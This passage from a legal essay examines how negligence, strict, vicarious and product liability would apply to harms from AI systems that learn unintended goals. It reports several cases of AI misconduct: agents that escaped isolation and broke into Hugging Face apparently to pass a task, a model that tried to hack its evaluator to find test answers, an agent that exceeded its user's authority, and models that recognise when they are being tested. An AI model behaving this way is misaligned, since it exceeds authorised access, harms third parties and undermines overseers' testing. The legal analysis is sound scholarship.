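If a developer only has to foresee that "an AI system might do something unintended", almost every harm is foreseeable. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating criticise removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that his proposal keeps foreseeability at the later stages of the negligence analysis, and that easier access to compensation is worthwhile in itself.

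The reply is weaker if courts also describe the harm in general terms at the later stages. Lior's *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* argues that they should do so for proximate cause, because companies know that misalignment is a problem and release their systems anyway. With both changes, duty and scope would exclude very few injuries caused by an unintended goal. Breach would still impose a real limit, because a claimant must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and merely failing to prevent "something unintended" is not careless.

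A general description also does little to settle who should pay when several parties were involved. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that such a description can establish a duty of care but argues that it cannot divide the fault between a developer and a user. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

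A California statute, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A developer can presumably still argue that it took reasonable care or that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the harm.

### What the developer should have found out

Courts judge carelessness by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because it should have found out. This standard can require the developer of a trained system to test it, and a developer that fails to do so then cannot defend itself simply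 by saying it didn't know.

Published research makes it hard for any serious developer to deny knowing that trained systems can learn unintended goals. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021, and Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 how badly a chosen proxy could work in health care. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that expert warnings and companies' own acknowledgement of the risk tend to show that misuse of AI is foreseeable, and the same reasoning applies to unintended goals. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company that has published a plan for that possibility can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

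A developer may know that the problem exists without knowing how to find it in a particular model. Moving the coin in CoinRun is an obvious test only in retrospect. Courts try not to judge defendants with hindsight, so it matters when the developer acted. A company selling software that uses cost as a measure of illness had a better excuse for not checking that measure in 2015 than it would have today. A small clinic that buys such software may know little about the research, and a court might reasonably expect it to rely on the vendor unless something looked wrong.

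Industry standards can help a court decide how much testing was enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat failure to follow them as strong evidence of negligence. But a standard is harder to set when a model may behave differently during a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test, so reasonable care may include monitoring the model in real use and reading records of what it did.

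### Would the missing test have prevented the harm?

A claimant who proves that the developer should have run a test must also prove that running it would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "tortious-aspect causation", meaning that the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury. If a model gives someone dangerous advice, the claimant has to show that proper testing would have led the developer to fix the model, add safeguards or keep it off the market. Weil argues that this will often be too difficult to prove with AI systems.

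A claimant can fail to prove that testing would have prevented the injury even when each step in the argument is likely. Suppose there was a 75% chance that the test would have revealed the unintended goal, an 80% chance that the developer would then have acted, and an 80% chance that its action would have prevented the injury. The chance that testing would have prevented the injury is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 48%, which is just short of more likely than not.

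Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In his main example, *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take double the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. By the same reasoning, if a developer should have tested for unintended goals because such goals can injure people, an injury from one would support a finding that the failure to test caused it.

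Courts have other ways to help plaintiffs prove causation. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the user would have heeded a proper warning. A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on a bad test result. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool with no lifeguard, and the California Supreme Court made the owners prove that their carelessness was not the cause. A lifeguard could have testified to how the two drowned, so the owners' failure to provide one also deprived the plaintiffs of evidence. A developer that skips a test similarly leaves plaintiffs without evidence of what the test would have shown.

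The claimant can still lose under these rules. The developer can try to show that the test would have found nothing, and is more likely to succeed if its model was good at recognising tests. That argument could also undermine the finding of breach, because a test that would have found nothing may not have been worth running. The claimant would then need to identify a more effective precaution, such as monitoring the model during real work.

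### Treating plain misbehaviour as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan also proposes making breach easier to prove. Many states already have a malfunction doctrine in product liability, which allows a defect to be inferred from plainly faulty behaviour alone. He would apply a version of it to negligence, so that if an AI model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find its developer careless without expert testimony or other evidence of breach. The developer could still offer evidence that it had taken care. In a stronger version, it would lose unless it proved that it had.

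The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that usually happens because somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it contradicted the developer's own specific intentions.

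The last definition would cover misgeneralization almost automatically. It may be too broad, because models fall short of their developers' intentions all the time without anyone being careless. The definition based on crimes and intentional torts is easier to apply and would cover the attack on Hugging Face. Neither definition works well for the hospital algorithm, which predicted cost exactly as its makers intended. Its patients would have to argue that it violated a clear expectation of safety, even though most would not have known it existed.

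Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of serious malfunctions could eventually find evidence of negligence, but he worries that the cost and uncertainty of finding it may discourage them from suing or reduce their settlements. They may also struggle to find experts, because many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, or depend on those companies for access. One objection to requiring less evidence is that claimants will uncover less about how companies behave. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unfair to make injured people pay to uncover this information for the public's benefit. He also expects them to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages.

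The inference of carelessness is strongest when a reasonable test would have exposed the problem. If a model can conceal its behaviour during tests, even a careful developer may release one that later malfunctions. This is a reason to prefer the weaker version of the doctrine, at least for faults that nobody can yet find reliably.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Developers do not seem to rely much on unforeseeability. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous misaligned behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks claiming impossibility would invite punitive damages, because the company would be admitting that it released a system it could not make safe.

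*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows how testing can become the main issue. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competitor, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing". It also says that Raine had an existing mental illness, which bears on causation.

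OpenAI can therefore cite the tests as evidence of care, while the family can argue that a week was too short and that a careful company would have learned more. Ramakrishnan's article, which he completed after the July 2026 break-in, reports these allegations and OpenAI's answer but no ruling on them. Another early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss, but by January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle, so it did not establish how much testing is enough.

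On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Reports of the complaint mention no negligence claim. Two of the ten counts in Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI did allege negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

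Foreseeability still matters to California's argument. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, and enough of the incidents came before July, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that it could not have expected another.

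OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In a negligence case, that reply could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability because it suggests the whole industry knew of the risk. It might help on breach if other labs took no better precautions. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. As of early December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were unproven.

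### Applying negligence to the two cases

A patient harmed by the hospital algorithm would have a good argument that the vendor was careless. When a developer has not run a test, there is usually doubt about whether it would have found the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues removed much of that doubt by running such a test and finding the fault. They also tried other prediction targets, so a claimant could show that a better one was available.

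The difficulty is proving that the score harmed a particular patient. Someone who suffered a serious complication of diabetes would have to show that a better score would have got them into the extra-help programme, and that the programme would probably have prevented the complication. The simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues shows that many people missed out on the programme, but it doesn't identify which of them would have stayed well with its help. The vendor could also blame the hospital, whose doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients below the automatic threshold.

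Negligence can apply to the break-in at Hugging Face even though OpenAI was using the agents internally and had not sold them, and it is clear that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI's attempt to isolate them suggests that it saw some danger in their getting out, and one of its teams had noticed them reaching the internet weeks earlier. A court would not need to decide why the agents broke in, because an intrusion into someone else's computers was a foreseeable kind of harm whatever the cause.

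But much of Hugging Face's loss was financial. Negligence law generally covers injury and property damage, and allows recovery for purely economic loss only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives a very similar example, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company has to spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. He concludes that existing tort law offers no remedy. Hugging Face might argue that having to rebuild its machines was property damage, but a court could see that as another expense of responding to the intrusion. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and those customers could face the same obstacle. Abungu's proposal would not help any of them, because it covers only personal injury.

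Ramakrishnan would solve this by requiring developers to take care not to create or release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if people did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely economic, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. The comparison with OpenAI is reasonably close if its staff had already seen the agents evading their restrictions. A court would still have to extend the law from supervising an employee to supervising software.

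### When negligence rewards looking

Negligence law gives a developer a reason to look for unintended goals when a court is likely to treat a missing test as carelessness and the victims can prove the rest of their case. The incentive is strongest when an affordable test can find the fault before release. The developer can then fix the system, and if some other harm occurs later, its records help show that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make those records more valuable, because a developer without them would have little to rebut the evidence of the malfunction itself.

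Requiring the claimant to show that the developer could have predicted the particular behaviour that caused the harm favours companies that never investigated. They can truthfully say they had no idea, whereas a company that did investigate may have a document predicting exactly what happened.

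## What changes if the developer must pay whether or not it was careful?

Under negligence, a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, and whoever its system hurt bears the loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears the loss instead. Common-law courts have long held people liable, without proof of their own carelessness, for harm caused by their unusually dangerous activities and for wrongs their employees commit at work. Either rule might apply to harm caused by a trained system.

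### Reservoirs, explosives and abnormal danger

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule from this case, a person who brings onto his land something likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for that damage even if he was careful, at least when the use of the land is unusual.

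British judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Read v J Lyons* (1947), an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) added the requirement that the defendant could have foreseen the type of damage, and *Transco v Stockport* (2004) confined the rule to interests in land. The rule is therefore unlikely to cover most AI harms in Britain, and a claimant who could use it would face the argument about foreseeability again.

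American courts kept a broader version. They often start from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, summarises the common law. Section 520 of the second Restatement of torts (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: how high the risk is, how serious the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Section 20 of the third Restatement (2010) requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives another, in which a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand.

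Under the second Restatement, common usage is one of six factors a court weighs in deciding whether an activity is subject to strict liability, but under the third it rules out strict liability entirely. Ramakrishnan expects it to become a serious obstacle as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous capabilities. Much depends on which activity the court considers. Using AI models is common, but training the most powerful ones is still uncommon because few companies can afford it.

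The doctrine also fits poorly when one company supplies a dangerous thing and somebody else uses it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about guns, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not to arise from improper use. That reasoning protects a developer when a criminal misuses its model, but gives less protection when the model causes harm by pursuing a goal no one intended, because that can happen without misuse.

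Strict liability of this kind would not compensate patients harmed by the hospital algorithm, because such software was in common use across American health systems and reasonable care could have removed the risk. Comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health revealed the fault.

### Harm that no known precaution would have prevented

Weil makes the most developed case for extending the doctrine to AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil argues that a negligence claim requires identifying something the defendant should have done differently. Some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court can't identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Under negligence, a developer that knows its model may behave this way can release it carefully and leave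 others to bear the risk.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a harmful proxy, nobody has yet invented the $1m test that would reveal the proxy. Retraining for $8m costs more than the $5m expected loss, so reasonable care does not require it. If releasing the model is worth only $3m, its release leaves society $2m worse off on average. Under negligence, the developer would release the model because it would keep the $3m and owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $5m, so it would hold the model back.

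Now suppose the release is worth $20m, so the developer goes ahead under either rule. Strict liability gives it a reason to invent the test, which would cut its expected costs from $5m to $1.8m. It would therefore spend up to $3.2m on the research for this model alone. Under negligence, inventing the test would cost the developer money. It owes nothing while the fault is undetectable, but once a cheap test exists, a court will expect it to run the test and make any repair, at an average cost of $1.8m. This is probably the best argument for strict liability for faults that nobody can yet find reliably, such as a model having learned to satisfy its grader. The argument assumes that victims can trace the harm and that the developer can pay.

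According to Ramakrishnan, Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in 2027, argues that strict liability makes causation easier to prove. The claimant described earlier, who could show only a 48% chance that the missing test would have prevented the injury, would lose under negligence but would have to prove only that the system caused the injury under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. Economists usually say that negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. In his example, a truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. Hardly any judge would let a jury decide whether the view justified the extra risk, but a strictly liable driver would have to take that risk into account. Weil treats releasing a frontier model (one of the most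 capable models) as a similar choice about whether to do an activity at all.

Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road. She lost because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket there at all if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, the court similarly allowed a claim that a company should never have sold its product. Jury instructions define carelessness by what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't distinguish between choosing to do something and how carefully it is done.

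This answer works best for a model so dangerous that nobody should release it. *Lance* was about selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, whereas most people who use a general-purpose model benefit from it. The third Restatement also allows judges to consider wider social concerns, and perhaps to find no duty, when a claimant argues that making a product was itself negligent. The gap Weil describes is therefore narrower than he suggests, but it exists for a useful model with a moderate risk that nobody knows how to remove.

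### Does the doctrine fit the Hugging Face break-in?

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) applied the doctrine to the break-in within days of its disclosure. AI companies themselves describe models that are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers, with guardrails that are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro asks why the law should treat the activity differently from blasting if some danger to digital infrastructure remains after every precaution. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Under the doctrine, judges and juries would not have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

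But the break-in is an awkward example of a danger that care cannot remove. Porcaro himself emphasises that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and, according to Reuters, took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. More care might well have prevented the attack or stopped it sooner, which makes this look like an ordinary negligence case. Another incident he mentions supports him better. A model under evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible test. If such attempts keep happening to different organisations, one company's carelessness is less likely to be the cause.

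The other difficulty is that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, as Porcaro acknowledges. Hugging Face mainly lost money and control over data. He thinks that courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt the same rule.

Legislation could remove most of these obstacles. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous. Under the bill, a court would not have to consider common usage. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, which is the most natural defence in a case of misgeneralization.

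However, the bill covers only catastrophic harm. Its definition of a high-capability model also excludes any model that a company designs and uses exclusively for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting, so the bill would not cover the hospital algorithm. Negligence and other existing claims would remain available, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). For most harm from a learned proxy, the injured person would have only those existing claims.

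### Treating the system like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Several scholars, including Lior, would extend this rule to AI. The developer or user would then be liable for anything the system does that would be a wrong if a person did it.

Ramakrishnan sees little conceptual difficulty with intentional wrongs. An agent that can choose means to an end has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, a court could easily identify the wrong a person would have committed by doing the same. Vicarious liability would also help people who lose only money, a loss negligence law generally does not compensate. Fraud is an intentional wrong, so an employer can owe compensation for an employee's fraud even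 when it owed the victim no duty of care.

Carelessness by a machine is much harder to define. A model may produce a medical diagnosis without any intelligible reasoning for a court to assess. The court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same model, their error rate will be the model's own, and by this test the model can never be negligent. Some tasks have no obvious comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and burns it down through a malfunction. A court could compare it with other assistants, but would have to decide whether they should share its design, its computing power or its tasks.

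Under vicarious liability, employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, which creates a problem when an AI system pursues an unintended goal. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies online, and it defrauds somebody in an unrelated conversation. The user and the developer could both say that the fraud had nothing to do with the job. So the further a learned goal takes a system from its assigned task, the easier it is to avoid vicarious liability. If a company publishes its model for anyone to download, its connection to what the model does is weaker still, because other people then put the model to work.

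Vicarious liability would suit the attack on Hugging Face better. The agents belonged to OpenAI, were working on a task it had set, and seem to have attacked in order to pass it. An employee who broke the law to finish an assigned job could well be acting within the scope of employment. A court would still have to decide what legal wrong the agents had committed. Tort law may give no remedy for the intrusion, but Ramakrishnan suggests that similar conduct could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, if the law treated an AI agent as capable of violating the Act.

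The hospital algorithm is the opposite case, because it was like an employee who accurately followed a bad instruction. Any fault lay with the people who gave the instruction, and a patient would have to sue them for their own negligence.

Vicarious liability can also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using a model's hacking capability. It could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could verify each user's identity with separate software and human checks. Ramakrishnan points out that if liability depends on whether the model behaved carelessly, the developer has some reason to choose the training even when identity checks would work as well or better. Similarly, a developer worried about a learned proxy might focus on making each decision look reasonable and neglect to compare decisions across thousands of cases, which would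 expose the proxy.

### When most of the benefit goes to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about medicine doses. The answers are worth $10m in total, of which the developer can collect $2m in fees, and they cause $3m of harm to people who misuse them. Society gains $7m, but a strictly liable developer loses $1m, so it will make the model refuse to answer. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing if answering is reasonable, so it lets the model answer.

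An English court gave a reply to this argument in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a farmer's hay. It held that if the profits of a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. But a developer's profits may be much smaller than a system's value to the public. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market for this reason.

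Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise AI development that benefits other people. Shavell proposes the same combination for dangerous activities generally. In the example, a payment of more than $1m for answering questions about doses would solve the problem, but a general grant would not, because the developer could accept it and still make the model refuse. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target payments so precisely across everything a general-purpose model does. That doubt seems right for now, though a subsidy might work for a narrow product such as a diagnostic tool.

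Many of his examples involve people misusing AI, and there the objection is very strong. A model that teaches a beginner to program may also have taught a future hacker, and few courts would make its developer pay for the hacking. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also argues against imposing strict liability on all AI, comparing it to the rules for dynamite users and lion tamers. It concedes that the idea is tempting because a fault in a neural network is difficult to prove.

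The objection is weaker when the developer could remove the unintended goal that causes the harm. The hospital algorithm's vendor could have avoided the harm without withdrawing the algorithm, by having it predict something other than cost. Strict liability would have encouraged that change without taking away the extra-help programme. The objection is stronger when no fix exists, the situation Weil cares most about. Strict liability may then keep a harmful model off the market, but it may also block one that does much more good than harm.

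A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would avoid most of his objection, because such behaviour is already strong evidence that the developer was careless. He still prefers to let juries infer negligence from the malfunction, partly because strict liability works badly when the harm is larger than the developer's assets.

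### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion developer

The judgment-proof problem is worst in a catastrophe, because a company that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to prevent even greater damage. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. The safer way carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might save the company, because a jury might find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

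In his more detailed example, a developer with $5bn of assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200bn, and it can choose among three sets of safety measures. For each set, the table adds the price of the measures to the developer's expected liability. That liability is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5bn, or zero if the developer has met the standard of care. For simplicity, the table ignores the small reduction in assets from paying for safety.

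| Safety measures | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, advanced measures required | Developer's cost: negligence, comprehensive measures required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

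The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. Under negligence, if a court requires the advanced measures, the developer adopts them because $50m buys complete protection from liability. If the court requires the comprehensive measures, complying costs $200m, and the developer would rather buy the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. The numbers therefore don't support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures.

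That is a problem for negligence, because a court applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive measures, which cost $150m more than the advanced ones and prevent a further $800m of expected harm. In this example, a court gets more safety by requiring only the advanced measures, even though reasonable care demands more. The court must also be fairly predictable, because if the developer thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the advanced measures will be found inadequate, the basic ones become cheaper again.

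Negligence keeps a modest advantage for richer companies. With these figures, a developer with more than $30bn would choose the comprehensive measures under negligence, if a court was sure to require them. Under strict liability, it would need more than $37.5bn to make the same choice. Some companies developing frontier models have far more than either amount, so the difference would matter for them only in a much larger catastrophe.

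Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability may shift decisions inside a company to people who worry less about risk. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices may save the company after a disaster. They can't make that argument under strict liability. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. He thinks negligence might reduce that temptation but wouldn't remove it.

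Weil's answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is insurance, and the paper discusses laws that would require developers to buy it before training or deploying advanced systems. Suppose the developer in the table had to buy cover for the full $200bn from an insurer that could check its safety measures and charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $2bn with the basic measures, $1bn with the advanced and $200m with the comprehensive. The developer's total costs would then match society's, so it would choose the comprehensive measures.

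This would work better than either liability rule alone if insurers would sell the policy. The Future of Life Institute justifies its bill partly by saying that a single failure could cause more damage than any insurer can absorb. If so, the bill's strict liability would not be enough to make developers take the largest risks fully into account. Weil also proposes larger punitive awards in cases where the harm was smaller but showed the risk of an uninsurable disaster.

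### Does strict liability make evidence more dangerous?

Before release, having to pay for all harm usually makes a developer want to know what its system has learned. Ramakrishnan argues that after harm has occurred, strict liability can make the developer less willing to look for evidence of what caused it. Under negligence, a test proving that the system caused an injury leads to an award only if the developer was also careless. Under strict liability, proof of causation is almost all the claimant needs, so producing that proof costs the developer more.

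The earlier example of a model already in use partly supports him. Testing raised a strictly liable developer's expected costs by $3.3m, mainly because it let victims trace harm that had already happened. Suppose that under negligence there is a 50% chance that a court will find the developer careless, whether or not it runs the test. Testing then raises its expected costs from $0.5m to $3.05m, an increase of $2.55m. The developer can expect to lose money by testing under either rule, but it loses more under strict liability.

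The result changes if victims can already trace all the harm. A strictly liable developer then expects to pay $5m without the test and $4.3m with it, so it tests and prevents the remaining harm. A developer judged by negligence expects to pay $2.5m without the test and $3.05m with it, so it doesn't test. Strict liability therefore makes a developer less willing to test when the results would give victims proof they lack, but more willing when victims already have that proof, as Hugging Face largely did.

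A developer can also avoid creating evidence by publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. When customers use a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can log what they do. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, and the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that developers benefit from this riskier choice under both negligence and strict liability, because victims must prove causation under either rule. Under negligence, however, a court may offset that benefit by finding that publishing the weights was careless, while under strict liability the court does not consider whether the developer was careless.

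What a developer knew still matters under strict liability. Punitive damages depend on it, and in practice juries may also award more for pain and suffering when they think a company behaved badly. A claimant who can win without proving fault will therefore still want the developer's test results and internal emails.

Legislators could abolish punitive damages so that companies would risk less by learning about dangers, but Ramakrishnan rejects this because ordinary damages often deter too little. A commentary from LawAI, a research organisation, argues instead for changing the grounds on which courts award punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, which the commentary says fits poorly with the aim of making up for inadequate deterrence. If courts dropped this requirement, a company could no longer avoid punitive damages just by staying ignorant of the dangers. It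 would also face larger awards when it had done nothing blameworthy, which would make the objection about benefits to other people more serious.

### What lawsuits tell the public

Negligence cases can reveal a company's behavior to outsiders. Ramakrishnan discusses *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), in which the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira use this point to make a general case for negligence. To prove fault, claimants have to investigate a company's precautions, its internal debates and the risks it accepted. What they find can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove fault, so they have less reason to investigate. Research that Ramakrishnan cites found that private litigants had helped start safety recalls in the American car industry by investigating defects.

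Such information could be very valuable when a learned goal causes harm. A court that simply ordered the hospital algorithm's vendor to pay would compensate the patients, but a case about why the vendor chose cost as the algorithm's target, and whether anyone had questioned that choice, might also alert hospitals using other products with the same fault. But most cases settle before trial, and a settlement can keep much of the evidence private.

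Ramakrishnan replies that claimants will investigate fault anyway to increase their damages. This is probably right when the harm is serious enough to make a large award likely. But in a small case, a claimant who can win by proving causation alone has little reason to pay for months of searching through a developer's files.

Inferring fault from a system's behaviour has a similar effect. Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without access to the underlying data (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). That makes the claim cheaper to bring, but nobody learns why the car ran the light.

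Lawsuits can uncover only information that exists, and companies that expect to be sued have a reason to create less of it. Jacob and Shapira's argument is therefore strongest for records that a company needs for other purposes, such as the logs that let investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. State attorneys general can also demand such records, and they can investigate whether or not Hugging Face sues. Axios reports that more than a dozen of them have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

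## When does a learned proxy make a system a defective product under American law?

American product liability law is stricter than negligence for some defects and almost the same as negligence for others. Under it, companies whose business is selling or distributing products must pay when a defect in one of their products injures someone or damages property, even if the victim did not buy the product.

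The early rules gave manufacturers little reason to inspect what they sold. According to Hylton's *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (2013), nineteenth-century courts generally let an injured consumer sue only the seller he had dealt with. One exception covered a seller who knew an article was dangerous and said nothing, so a seller who never discovered the defect escaped. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car wheel crumbled and injured the car's owner. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and sold the car through a dealer, but New York's highest court let the owner sue Buick for failing to inspect the wheel. A company that builds an app on another company's AI model is in much the same position as Buick.

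### Is a model a product?

The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent long periods talking to characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed the product liability claims to go ahead.

Courts don't usually treat ideas, words or images as products, so Conway separated the app from what its characters said. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks and the decision to give characters human mannerisms. The ruling didn't cover claims about the ideas expressed in the app.

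A learned proxy can fall on either side of this line. Suppose a chatbot learns in training that it scores well by keeping people talking, and it encourages a lonely user to avoid his friends. The goal came from how the company scored the model, which looks like design, but it affects the user only through words. Conway's reasoning helps the claimant, since she accepted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

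A court might also treat a hospital's risk score as information rather than a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it and became severely ill. But the court distinguished the book from technical tools such as aviation charts, and suggested that software might be a product when it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". That phrase describes misgeneralization well, but the court's suggestion was a passing remark that other courts need not follow.

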